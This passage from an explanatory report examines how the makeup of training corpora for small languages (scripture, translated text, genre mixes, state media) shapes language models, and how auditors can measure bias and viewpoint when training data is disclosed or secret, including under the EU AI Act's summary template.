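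A simple experiment would compare a model trained on JW300 with one trained on the same amount of secular text. Speakers of the language could write 200 neutral prompts and give them to both models. Suppose the JW300 model gave religious completions to 40 prompts (20 percent) and the secular model to 10 (5 percent). The gap of 15 percentage points would be more than four times its standard error.

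There seems to be no newer count of this kind, although developers still rely on scripture, as Vashai and Maiti did for Tangkhul in 2026. Azunre and colleagues hoped to reduce the bias by training their model further on a new collection of 25,421 Twi sentences with English translations. The Kiriol results suggest that even a small amount of such text could make a noticeable difference.

### One genre at a time

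Researchers can test genre the same way if they have enough text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used the English part of HPLT 2.0, which their genre classifier had already labelled. They trained a separate model on each of nine main genres, two narrower ones and one mixture. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The team skipped the corpus's final cleaning step because it might have removed more of some genres than others.

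The models were then tested on nine standard English benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Training on instructions or on descriptions of things or people produced some of the best models. Opinion, which includes reviews and blogs, came fourth, while news was among the worst. No main genre on its own matched the full mixture, but a combination of instructions, descriptions and opinion beat both the full mixture and FineWeb, a widely used English corpus. Adding forum discussions and transcribed speech to that combination lowered the scores.

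The models' ranking depended heavily on the test. The model trained on instructions was among the best at reasoning about physical objects and among the worst at general knowledge. The one trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations but poorly on hard science questions. However, no model improved by more than about 3 percentage points on the social questions during training. The model trained on song lyrics and poems was one of the worst, but none of the tests involved poetry.

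The web corpus for some languages, such as Macedonian, is mostly news. Given these results, a Macedonian model might do better on such tests if its developers used less news and more instructions. However, the experiment covered only English, and it trained only one model per dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The "opinion" genre also includes sermons, but its good result doesn't show that sermons alone would make a good corpus. The experiment may be impossible to repeat for a small language, since it would need billions of tokens in each genre.

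### Four corpora and nine European languages

Oepen and colleagues used the same design to compare whole corpora. For each of nine European languages, they trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from HPLT 3.0, HPLT 2.0, FineWeb and MADLAD-400. The languages were Basque, Catalan, Czech, Finnish, French, Galician, Norwegian, Spanish and Ukrainian.

The team began with 127 tasks, including reading comprehension, world knowledge and the detection of toxic language, and favoured tasks that people had written in the language itself. Each task had at least three differently worded prompts, because a model's score can depend on the wording. To combine the tasks, the team rescaled each score:

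rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

A model that gets 40 percent on questions with four possible answers, where guessing would give 25, therefore scores 15/75, or 20 percent.

MADLAD-400, the oldest and smallest of the four corpora, came first. HPLT 3.0 was second, and HPLT 2.0 and FineWeb were about equal. The result is more surprising because the team repeated text during training if a corpus had fewer than 100 billion tokens in a language. MADLAD-400 has only 10 billion tokens of Catalan, so the team trained the model on them about ten times, compared with four or five times for HPLT 3.0.

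Oepen and colleagues can't explain the result and call for further studies. The four corpora differ in their crawls, language detectors, filters and deduplication, so the comparison shows which text works better but not why. A separate test in Spanish changed only the quality score that the HPLT pipeline gives each document. The lowest-scoring text produced a worse model, but the highest-scoring text was not clearly better than a random sample, possibly because it was less varied.

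The comparison was least informative for the smallest languages. The team left Basque and Galician out of the final results because their tasks were unsuitable. One reason was that scores did not rise steadily during training. The final ranking is based on 26 tasks in seven languages, all of which have far more text than Wolof or Zarma.

### Adding translated text on purpose

A developer with too little text in a language can translate some from English. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, researchers machine-translated about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational English web pages, into nine languages, one sentence at a time. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the English originals and the translations.

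The model trained on translated text did better in Swahili and Welsh than all the models it was compared with. Its average accuracy in Swahili was 44.4 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for Google's Gemma, which was twice as large. In Welsh it scored 38.7 percent, compared with 37.1 percent for a larger model built specifically for British languages. In Spanish, where other developers had plenty of original text, it scored 45.3 percent, below Gemma's 49.4 percent. Translation therefore seems to help most in languages with little original text. But the other models also differed in size, training procedure and other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment.

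Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained Indonesian and Tamil models on original text, on text translated from English, or on translations followed by a smaller amount of original text. In one test, the models had to choose the grammatical sentence from each pair, where guessing would give 50 percent. The results below are for the largest models, which had 774 million parameters.

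| Training text | Indonesian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Translated | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Translated, then original | 54.5% | 72.8% |

Translations alone were a poor substitute for original text, but they were useful as a first stage of training. Models trained first on translations and then on original text predicted original text better than models trained only on the same amount of original text. In Tamil, they even beat a model trained on twice as much original text, even though the translation program was very bad at Tamil, with a BLEU score of 4.6. However, models trained on translations were worse at recognising toxic language in Indonesian, and Velasco and Roque conclude that tasks which depend on culture need more original text.

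The original and translated texts in this experiment also covered different subjects, so the gaps between them can't all be due to translation. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) examined how translation affects language by training small models on English translated from 24 languages. The models were worse at predicting original English and at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Translation programs are usually better at producing English than at producing smaller languages, so the effect in Welsh or Swahili is probably larger.

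Myntti and colleagues report the one result on unselected translations. Their model trained on pages that the classifier had labelled as machine translation was among the three worst, and did worse than random guessing on hard science questions. Those pages were whatever website owners had chosen to translate, such as advertising, while FineWeb-Edu contains selected educational text. The choice of what to translate may matter more than the quality of the translation.

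That choice also decides whose subjects and assumptions enter the corpus. Oepen and colleagues have published English web text translated into 36 languages and language variants, about 3.3 trillion tokens in total. If the tokens are spread evenly, each language has about 92 billion. HPLT 3.0 has 3.2 billion tokens of Basque, so a developer who used all of both would train a Basque model on roughly 97 percent translated text. Anything missing from the English source would be missing from all 36 translations. African American Language, for example, is almost absent from FineWeb-Edu.

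This drawback may be acceptable for chemistry or general medicine, since a correct explanation of insulin is useful in any language, but it is much harder to justify for law, history or politics. Oepen and colleagues report encouraging early results but want more research into the pitfalls and the ethical and legal risks before developers rely on such text. Training on original text last, as Velasco and Roque did, looks sensible, but nobody has shown that it also removes an American perspective, because their tests measured only language skills.

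### Tests without a viewpoint score

None of these experiments scored viewpoint. Nearly all of their tests have an answer key or a reference translation, so a model whose output praised the government whenever politics came up could still get full marks for grammar, physics and reading comprehension. The Twi completions come closest, since they show which subjects appear in a model's output unprompted, but they don't measure opinion. The main exception, described in a later section, is an experiment that continued a model's pretraining on Chinese state media.

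A similar experiment in a small language would need text about the same events from two sources. Researchers could collect 5,000 articles each from a ministry's website and an independent newspaper, match them by date, topic and length, and further train a copy of the same model on each set. They would then ask both copies questions such as whether a dam will benefit the region. Speakers of the language with different opinions about the dam would rate the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. A third copy trained on unrelated text would show which side the original model already favored.

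### Translated tests, small models and help from English

Translated benchmarks are a particular problem for experiments with translated training text. Most of the Swahili and Welsh model's benchmarks were adapted from English ones. A model that has read translated American web pages has an advantage on translated American questions, because the phrasing and subjects are familiar. Its lead in Swahili might shrink on questions written in Tanzania or Kenya. Velasco and Roque avoided part of this problem by testing on original text, although they used translated examples to prepare their models for tasks such as toxicity detection.

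All the models here are also tiny by current standards. Velasco and Roque found that larger models trained only on translations generally predicted original text better than smaller ones, which suggests that some weaknesses shrink as models grow. But their largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, and a skew in viewpoint may not shrink in the same way.

The biggest difference from a finished chatbot may be the presence of other languages. The Kiriol systems started from nothing, while a commercial model learns Swahili along with huge amounts of English. It may be able to answer a question about diabetes in Swahili even if it has never seen a Swahili page on the subject. To measure how much this hides, researchers could train four models, using two Swahili corpora, each with and without the same English text. If Δ is the gap between the two corpora without English and Δ′ the gap with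 it, the share of the gap that English hides is

1 − Δ′/Δ

As an invented example, suppose two models are trained without English text. The one trained on scripture answers 30 percent of health questions correctly, and the one trained on varied Swahili text answers 50 percent. With English text added to their training data, they score 62 and 66 percent. The gap falls from 20 points to 4, so adding English hides 80 percent of it. Researchers would still need to read the answers, because even a correct one may be written for American patients.

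## Auditing models whose training text is secret

Most of the methods described so far require access to the training text. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to rely on what a company discloses and on how its model behaves.

### The EU's disclosure form

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

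Companies choose one of three ranges for the amount of text, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. They also describe the languages, "focusing in particular on EU official languages", but don't have to say how much text is in any of them. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Swahili could therefore have the same summary as one trained on 10 billion.

The rules about websites are stricter. A company must list the top 10 percent of the websites it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 websites, whichever is fewer. Since most websites are tiny, a complete list would probably include the main newspapers and broadcasters even in fairly small languages. An auditor could search the list for Bible websites and count the websites under each country's domain, but wouldn't know how much text came from each website.

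However, this rule covers only pages that the company collected itself. Pages from Common Crawl are exempt because they count as part of a public dataset, and a company only has to name and link to its large public datasets. "Large" means more than 3 percent of all the public data of the same kind that the company used. If a company used ten trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion. AraMix, the combined Arabic corpus from an earlier section, has 178 billion tokens, so the company wouldn't have to name it.

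The European Commission hopes that the summaries will help other companies judge how diverse a model's training data is and protect linguistic and cultural diversity. But the summaries don't have to give the exact mix of sources, because the Commission also wants to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this compromise. The organisation had proposed that the summaries give precise figures for the size and composition of each dataset, which someone auditing the data for a small language would need.

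### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries to assess for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. One of the five, for Microsoft's Phi-4, may not have been intended as a summary under the Act. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

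Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and that it contacted developers that had not published the form. Companies that break the disclosure rules risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But pressure over copyright will probably do more for publishers who want to know whether a company used their articles than for people who want to know how much Zarma text a model was trained on.

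The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, runs the website *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December, the site listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. Published summaries can be incomplete. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no company had named the specific websites it crawled.

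### One sentence about languages

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes the languages in one sentence, which mentions strong coverage of English and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages and others from around the world. English is the only language it names. It gives no figure even for Irish and Maltese, official EU languages with little text online.

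OpenAI lists categories of sources, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", instead of individual websites. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which snapshots it used. An auditor could study Common Crawl's Swahili pages, but wouldn't know which of them OpenAI's filters kept.

The part about synthetic data is the most useful for small languages. OpenAI uses AI models to generate extra training examples where specialised data is scarce, including in some languages, but doesn't name the languages or give amounts. So a Wolof speaker can't find out whether GPT-6 Astra learned Wolof mainly from text produced by people or by other models.

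The AI Accountability Lab gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Apertus, a model that the Swiss AI Initiative released in 2025, got an A and an A+. These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, not how much outsiders can learn about its corpus. An image model from Bria AI also scored highly, partly because the form requires little information about licensed data, the only kind the model used.

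The developers of Apertus released the means to reconstruct its training data, so anyone can audit it without relying on the form. The data contains about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and roughly 40 percent of the text is in languages other than English. Much of the non-English text came from FineWeb2, where Bible websites and Wikipedia supply most of the documents in most languages. "More than 1,800 languages" is therefore a much weaker claim than it seems.

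A company could disclose far more about small languages without publishing its corpus. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the summary for Bielik, a Polish model, names the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia. In less than a line, this shows a Silesian speaker that the model was trained on encyclopedia articles in Silesian. Adding the word count and the five largest websites for each language would hardly reveal a trade secret, at least for languages in which a few websites supply nearly all the text.

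### The Gates Foundation's coalition

In September 2026, the Gates Foundation announced a coalition to make AI work in more languages. Its partners include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Masakhane, the African research community that had to stop using JW300. The coalition aims to let an estimated 3.4 billion people use AI in their own language and voice within five years, according to the foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*.

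The partners plan to build open datasets, develop benchmarks, turn the data into working tools and protect privacy and consent. They also promise to report on their progress. None of these commitments requires a company to disclose what its training corpora contain. Auditors will be able to inspect the new open datasets, but not the web text that companies mix them with. A benchmark could show that a model answers health questions well in Hausa, even if nearly all its training text about Nigerian politics came from one broadcaster.

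### Changing the person in a sentence

When the training text is secret, an auditor can still test how a model treats different groups. Das, Guha and Semaan trace this method to an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs. CVs with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, applied the idea to Bengali, which has more than 260 million speakers but relatively little training data. They tested models for sentiment analysis, which rate how positive or negative a text is. The team compared the ratings of sentences that had similar content and structure but expressed a different gender, religion or nationality. If a model rates "My uncle opened a shop" higher than "My aunt opened a shop",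 the person's gender must have made the difference. (This pair is invented.)

A list of English swaps would not work in Bengali. Its pronouns don't show gender, so a test has to use names or words for relatives. Vocabulary can also reveal who is speaking. Most people in Bangladesh call water "pani", while most in the Indian state of West Bengal say "jol". (The paper has the two words the wrong way round.)

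The team fine-tuned two pretrained models, the multilingual mBERT and the Bengali model BanglaBERT, separately on each of the 19 Bengali sentiment datasets it found through Google's dataset search, which produced 38 models. The counts in the table, calculated from the percentages in the paper, show how many models gave significantly higher ratings to one group.

| Comparison | Favoured the first group | Favoured the second group | Neither |
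|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| Muslim or Hindu | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| Bangladeshi or Indian | 19 | 10 | 9 |

Chance can't explain so many differences. If no model were biased, a test at the usual 5 percent level would flag about two of the 38 in each row. But the counts don't show how large the differences were. Suppose a model rates 1,000 pairs, and the gaps average 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003. The average gap is about three times that, so it is clearly significant, but it would still be too small to matter for most uses.

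In two of the three rows, the group that most models favoured is also the majority among Bengali speakers, of whom about 70 percent are Muslim and 57 percent Bangladeshi. A higher rating doesn't show that the models were trained on more text by these groups, because a group can appear often in a corpus but mostly in complaints.

Das and colleagues found no significant relationship between the models' biases and the backgrounds of the people who had made the datasets. But most of these people were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi, so there were few others to compare them with. Models built on BanglaBERT were generally less biased than those built on mBERT, but no dataset produced models that were unbiased on all three comparisons.

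The first two rows are discouraging for anyone trying to infer what the pretraining corpus contained. Each pretrained model accounts for only 19 of the 38 results, so the 23 models that favoured men must include at least four built on each. At least one pretrained model therefore favoured men after tuning on some datasets and women after tuning on others. The same is true of Muslims and Hindus. An auditor who saw only one of the finished models could easily have blamed the pretraining text for a bias that depended on the tuning data.

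### Is a lower bias score more than noise?

Auditors often translate an English bias test and compare the scores. If a model prefers fewer stereotypes in Swahili, they may conclude that it is fairer in Swahili, or even that its Swahili training text was less prejudiced. Harsh Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation: Why Lower Bias Scores Don't Mean Fairer Models*, examined whether such a conclusion is justified. (The paper is unrelated to Nicholas and Bhatia's primer of the same name.)

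Kumar tested ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on 362 English items, most of them from two existing tests, StereoSet and BBQ. Each item has a context, a continuation that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Google Translate produced versions in seven other languages. If ℓ₊ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives the stereotyped continuation, and ℓ₋ the average for the other one, the score is

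e^ℓ₊ / (e^ℓ₊ + e^ℓ₋)

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means that the model leans towards the stereotype.

Translation changes the wording of a sentence as well as its language. To measure how much wording alone matters, Kumar translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back into English, and had a language model rewrite 100 of them. The average gap between the original and reworded English is the noise floor. Some gap would appear even if rewording had no overall effect, because an average over a limited number of items is never exactly zero. If the changes in individual items have a standard deviation σ, the expected size of the average change over *n* items is

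σ√(2/(π*n*))

With σ at 0.20 and 360 items, that comes to about 0.008, which is also the typical gap that Kumar measured.

A separate test checked whether each drop could be due to chance. If the language made no difference, an item's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. The test therefore reversed the signs of the changes at random 20,000 times and counted how often the resulting average change was at least as large as the real one. In the table, a reliable drop is one that passed this test after a correction for the number of tests.

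| Language | Average score | Stereotype preferred | Drop from English | Models with a reliable drop | Same choice as in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.536 | 63% | | | |
| English, reworded | | | 0.008 (gap) | 0 of 10 | 70% |
| Spanish | 0.528 | 57% | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 63% |
| French | 0.519 | 57% | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 62% |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 54% | 0.019 | 3 of 10 | 58% |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 56% | 0.020 | 5 of 10 | 59% |
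| Korean | 0.510 | 54% | 0.026 | 5 of 10 | 56% |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 51% | 0.029 | 6 of 10 | 54% |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 54% | 0.030 | 8 of 10 | 57% |

All ten models scored lower in each of the seven other languages than in English, but these 70 results are weaker evidence than they seem because every model was tested on the same translations. Kumar therefore averaged each item's change in score across the models and compared it with the change from rewording the English. Scores in Hindi, Swahili and Korean clearly dropped further than scores in reworded English. Those in Arabic, Chinese and French barely did, and those in Spanish did not.

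The test can easily miss small effects. When Kumar added artificial shifts to the reworded English scores, the test detected 94 percent of shifts of 0.06 but only 19 percent of shifts of 0.02. Detecting a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items per language, so finding no difference between English and Swahili with 100 translated items is weak evidence that none exists.

Bad translation explains only part of the drop. With faithful translations alone, scores fell 0.018 further than with rewording, compared with 0.020 overall.

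### Why a lower average is not less bias

A model's average score can fall toward neutral because its preferences are weaker, or because they point in opposite directions and cancel out. In an invented example where 0.5 is neutral, a model scores 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 on four English items. The average is 0.6, and the scores are on average 0.1 from neutral. On the Hindi versions, it scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is now 0.5, but the scores are on average 0.15 from neutral, so the model's preferences are stronger in Hindi than in English.

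Kumar's results look more like this example than like a real reduction in bias. Individual scores stayed about as far from neutral as in English, but followed a different pattern. Items' English scores correlated at 0.48 with their reworded English scores, but at only 0.23 with their translated scores. Random variation alone doesn't explain this, at least in Hindi and Spanish, where rewording a translated item gave a similar score (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82). The models had stable preferences in these languages, but these often differed from their preferences in English.

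Swahili is the only low-resource language in the study, and the explanation is less certain for it because Kumar did not run this check on it. The models made the same choice in Swahili as in English on 54 percent of items, when unrelated choices would match on about 50 percent. They were also worse in Swahili at telling the two sensible continuations from an unrelated one, and two of the ten models were not built to cover Swahili. A model that barely understands a language will often choose for reasons that have nothing to do with stereotypes, so its average will be close to 0.5, the same score an unbiased model would get.

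The stereotypes in the comparison also all came from English items. A low score can't show whether a model has absorbed prejudices between ethnic groups in Kenya or Tanzania, because no item covers them. Swahili speakers would have to write new items to test for these prejudices, and auditors could then compare models with each other in Swahili instead of comparing Swahili with English.

### Tracing errors to corpus counts

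An auditor can learn more about training text from a model's scores by comparing them with counts from a corpus. The auditor lists names, foods and places from two cultures, puts them into the same sentences and records where the model makes mistakes, then counts how often each item occurs in the corpus. If the model mostly fails on rare items, a lack of text is a likely cause.

Tarek Naous and Wei Xu (2025) investigated such errors in *On the Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*. Their Arabic and English test, CAMeL-2, has 58,086 names and other items associated with Arab or Western culture and 367 sentence contexts to put them in. Models showed a smaller performance gap between the two cultures in English than in Arabic, which seems odd if they have simply read too little about Arab culture.

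Part of the explanation is that models had trouble in Arabic with some items that were very frequent in the training text, because the same word had several meanings. For instance, the name Jamila is also the Arabic word for "beautiful", and Arabic has no capital letters to mark names. In English text, "Jamila" is almost always a person. Words shared with other languages written in Arabic script, such as Persian and Urdu, caused similar problems.

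Tokenizers make this worse. They usually keep frequent words whole and split rare ones into pieces, so a single token has to represent the name, the adjective and perhaps a Persian word. Naous and Xu found that the problem grew with the size of a model's Arabic vocabulary, so adding Arabic tokens can make some names harder for a model to handle.

So an auditor can't rely on string counts alone. If a word occurs *c* times and is a name in a share *r* of cases, the training text contains the name about *cr* times. Suppose one word occurs a million times but is a name in only 2 percent of cases, while another occurs 50,000 times and is a name in 90 percent. The text then contains the first name 20,000 times and the second 45,000 times, although the first word is 20 times as common. A speaker of the language can estimate *r* by reading a sample, but finding two names in 100 occurrences is consistent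 with a true share of 0.2 to 7 percent, which for the first word means between about 2,000 and 70,000 uses as a name.

If a model's training corpus is secret, an auditor can use an open one as a substitute. GPT-6 Astra's training text includes Common Crawl, the source of FineWeb2, so a name that is very rare in FineWeb2 may well be rare in Astra's training text too. But FineWeb2 contains none of the text that OpenAI obtained through partnerships or generated itself, which could be most of the model's training text in a small language.

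### Several causes for one answer

Suppose a chatbot answers a Tanzanian patient's question about diabetes in fluent Swahili and tells them to check their insurance coverage. The model may have been trained on American pages machine-translated into Swahili, or it may have learned the advice in English and reproduced it in Swahili. The advice may also have come from later tuning, or from a web page the chatbot found while answering.

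Web search is the easiest of these to test. The auditor turns it off and asks the question again several times. If the advice disappears, a retrieved page was probably the source. The EU form doesn't help here because its mandatory sections don't require companies to describe retrieved text, although the European Commission acknowledges that such text may strongly influence a model's answers.

To test for the effect of tuning, an auditor would compare the finished model with the version from before tuning, which some developers of open models publish. For a closed model, the summary at best lists possible sources. Besides web text, OpenAI lists conversations from products such as ChatGPT, examples written by experienced professionals, and synthetic examples that teach a model to follow instructions. GPT-6 Astra could have learned what a helpful answer about diabetes looks like from any of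 these.

It is much harder to tell translated Swahili pages from transfer out of English, because both would lead to American advice. What matters is how much more likely the answer is under one explanation than under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(answer | translated pages) / P(answer | transfer from English)

Suppose the auditor considers both explanations equally likely at first. If the insurance advice would appear in 60 percent of answers from a model trained on the translated pages and 50 percent of answers from a model trained without them, seeing it once raises the probability that the training text included those pages only from 50 to about 55 percent. Asking more questions would help if the auditor knew these two rates, but estimating them would require training models with and without the translated pages.

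Auditors can look for more specific traces. For instance, they can check whether a model has memorised particular passages or compare its political answers in different languages, as researchers have done with state media. With Apertus, they could also search the training text for Swahili pages that mention insurance. If there were none, they could rule out translated pages as the cause.

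## State media in training text and in model answers

State media are news outlets that a government owns, funds or runs. Researchers have counted these outlets' pages in training corpora, trained a model on some of their text, and compared chatbots' political answers across languages. These studies come closest to tracing a skewed viewpoint from the training text to the finished model.

### State media by language

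Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the English corpus FineWeb and the multilingual FineWeb2 for pages from state media. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor (2025), a database that grades outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. They merged its seven grades into two, independent (such as the BBC) and controlled (such as Russia's RT). A language model suggested web addresses for each outlet, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then extracted every page that matched one of the resulting 1,183 addresses.

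The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million pages, 79 million of them in English. The table shows some of the other languages.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb2 | From state media | Controlled | Independent | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0% | 37.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
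| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Amharic | 428,000 | 6.5% | 43.7% | 56.3% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Swahili | 1.2 million | 4.7% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 24.7% | 0.5% |

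The last three columns are shares of the state media pages. Russian has about 7 million state media pages, far more than any small language, but its corpus is so large that they make up only 1 percent of it. State media are about as prominent in Māori and Scottish Gaelic as in Khmer, but the Māori and Gaelic pages come from independent public broadcasters.

The labels apply to whole outlets, so pages labeled as state media can be about subjects other than politics. One sample page in the dataset, from Azerbaijan's state news agency, is about how bees make honey. The method also misses outlets that mainly broadcast on radio or television. The team did not calculate state media's share of each language's news, which would be higher than the figures in the table and probably more relevant to political questions.

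### Whose government?

A language's controlled pages often come from governments other than that of the country where most of its speakers live, as the paper's page counts by country show. FineWeb2 has almost 20,000 state media pages in Turkmen, but Turkmenistan's outlets have fewer than 10,000 pages in all languages other than English, so at least half of the Turkmen pages must come from other countries' outlets. The same comparison for Khmer shows that at least 9,000 of the 92,000 controlled pages come from outside Cambodia.

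The foreign share is even larger in Swahili. About 57,000 Swahili pages come from state media, but Kenyan and Tanzanian state outlets together have only 2,530 non-English pages. Most of the rest presumably come from the foreign services of European broadcasters. A model trained on this text may get a fairly independent account of Tanzanian politics, but one selected by editors in London or Bonn.

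The Uyghur figure is the highest in the dataset and the hardest to interpret. About 17,300 pages are from controlled outlets, which the appendix doesn't name, and 12,200 have no label. Chinese state media publish in Uyghur, but the US-government-funded Radio Free Asia also had a Uyghur service. Li and colleagues list the address of Radio Free Asia's English pages and say they matched pages by domain, so they probably collected its Uyghur pages too.

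If so, those pages count as controlled. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) classes the broadcaster's parent agency as independent from 2022 to 2024 and as state-controlled since 2025. State Media Monitor changed the label because of a presidential order to dismantle the agency and the appointment of politically aligned managers. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to pages from every year. But FineWeb2 ends in April 2024, so it can't contain anything that Radio Free Asia published under the new management. (The monitor also advises assessing Radio Free Asia separately from its parent agency.)

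The two possible sources would skew a model in opposite directions. Chinese state media defend Beijing's policies in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, while Radio Free Asia reported extensively on mass detention there. The published percentages don't show which view dominates the Uyghur text, but anyone who downloads the dataset can find out, because each record includes a web address and a country.

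The balance has probably changed since 2024. State Media Monitor reports that funding freezes and purges left most US-funded broadcasters dormant in 2025. Newer crawls can still collect their old articles, but new Uyghur text from state media probably comes mostly from China.

### When independent outlets block crawlers

In English, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. This looks as if controlled outlets had flooded the web. But over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all pages. These shares and the sizes of the crawls give approximate page counts:

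| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Independent | 470,000 | 20,000 |

The number of controlled pages grew by about a sixth, while more than 95 percent of the independent ones disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute most of the recent change to independent publishers that have opted out of web crawling. The controlled share also jumped in 2016, but that was because controlled pages more than doubled while independent ones held steady. The paper dates the second shift to late 2024, but in its own figures the controlled share had reached 80 percent by May of that year. Relabelling US broadcasters explains a smaller part of the rise. With labels from 2022, the controlled share would still have risen from 33 to 82 percent.

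If *C* is the number of controlled pages and *I* the number of independent ones, the controlled share is

*C* / (*C* + *I*)

so it rises whenever *I* falls, even if controlled outlets publish nothing new. Amharic has about 12,200 controlled pages and 15,700 independent ones. If the independent ones fell by 95 percent, as in English, the controlled share would rise from 44 to 94 percent.

Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, including copyright and lost advertising revenue. But a small language may have only two or three independent news sites, so if one of them blocks crawlers, the language's corpus can lose much of its independent journalism. Nobody seems to have measured how much languages like Amharic have already lost this way. Li and colleagues did not publish trends for individual small languages, and FineWeb2 ends before much of the English decline.

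### Two versions of Crimea

Li and colleagues compared how controlled Russian and Ukrainian media describe events, which page counts don't show. They used language models to extract factual statements from 269,001 articles and grouped the statements by topic. Russian outlets published 215,984 of the English articles and Ukrainian outlets only 4,066, and more than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained only Russian outlets' statements. Coverage in the Russian and Ukrainian languages was much more even. The two sides also described the same events differently. For example, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia" in 2014, while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia annexed it.

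To find out which differences best distinguish the two sides, the team prepared 19 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an article describes Crimea as part of Russia. A language model answered them for each English article about Crimea. A program chose the questions one at a time, always taking the one that would leave the least uncertainty about which country the article came from. It measured uncertainty as entropy:

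*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If Russia and Ukraine are equally likely, *H* is 1. A question would reduce *H* to 0.47 if a "yes" made Russia 90 percent likely and a "no" made Ukraine 90 percent likely. The program's most frequent question was whether an article described Crimea as part of Russia, which it used for 93.9 percent of the articles it sampled.

This is one of the few methods in corpus auditing that measure viewpoint directly. Auditors could use it in a small language to compare a ministry's articles about a dam with those of its critics. They would need speakers of the language to write the questions and a language model that can answer them reliably. They would also need articles whose side is already known, so they couldn't use the method to find a viewpoint that nobody thought to include.

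### State wording on other websites

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese state media from training text to chatbots in six studies. In the first, they searched for the text itself rather than web addresses. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. They compared these with all 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus that combines mC4 and OSCAR.

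The comparison used runs of five words. If each run occurs only once in a document, the similarity of two documents is

shared runs / √(runs in the first × runs in the second)

and the team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. For example, a 300-word article contains 296 runs and a 600-word web page contains 596. If the page copies 100 consecutive words, the two share 96 runs, and the similarity is 96/√(296 × 596), or 0.23. The page would count as a match even though most of its text is original.

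More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese corpus and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

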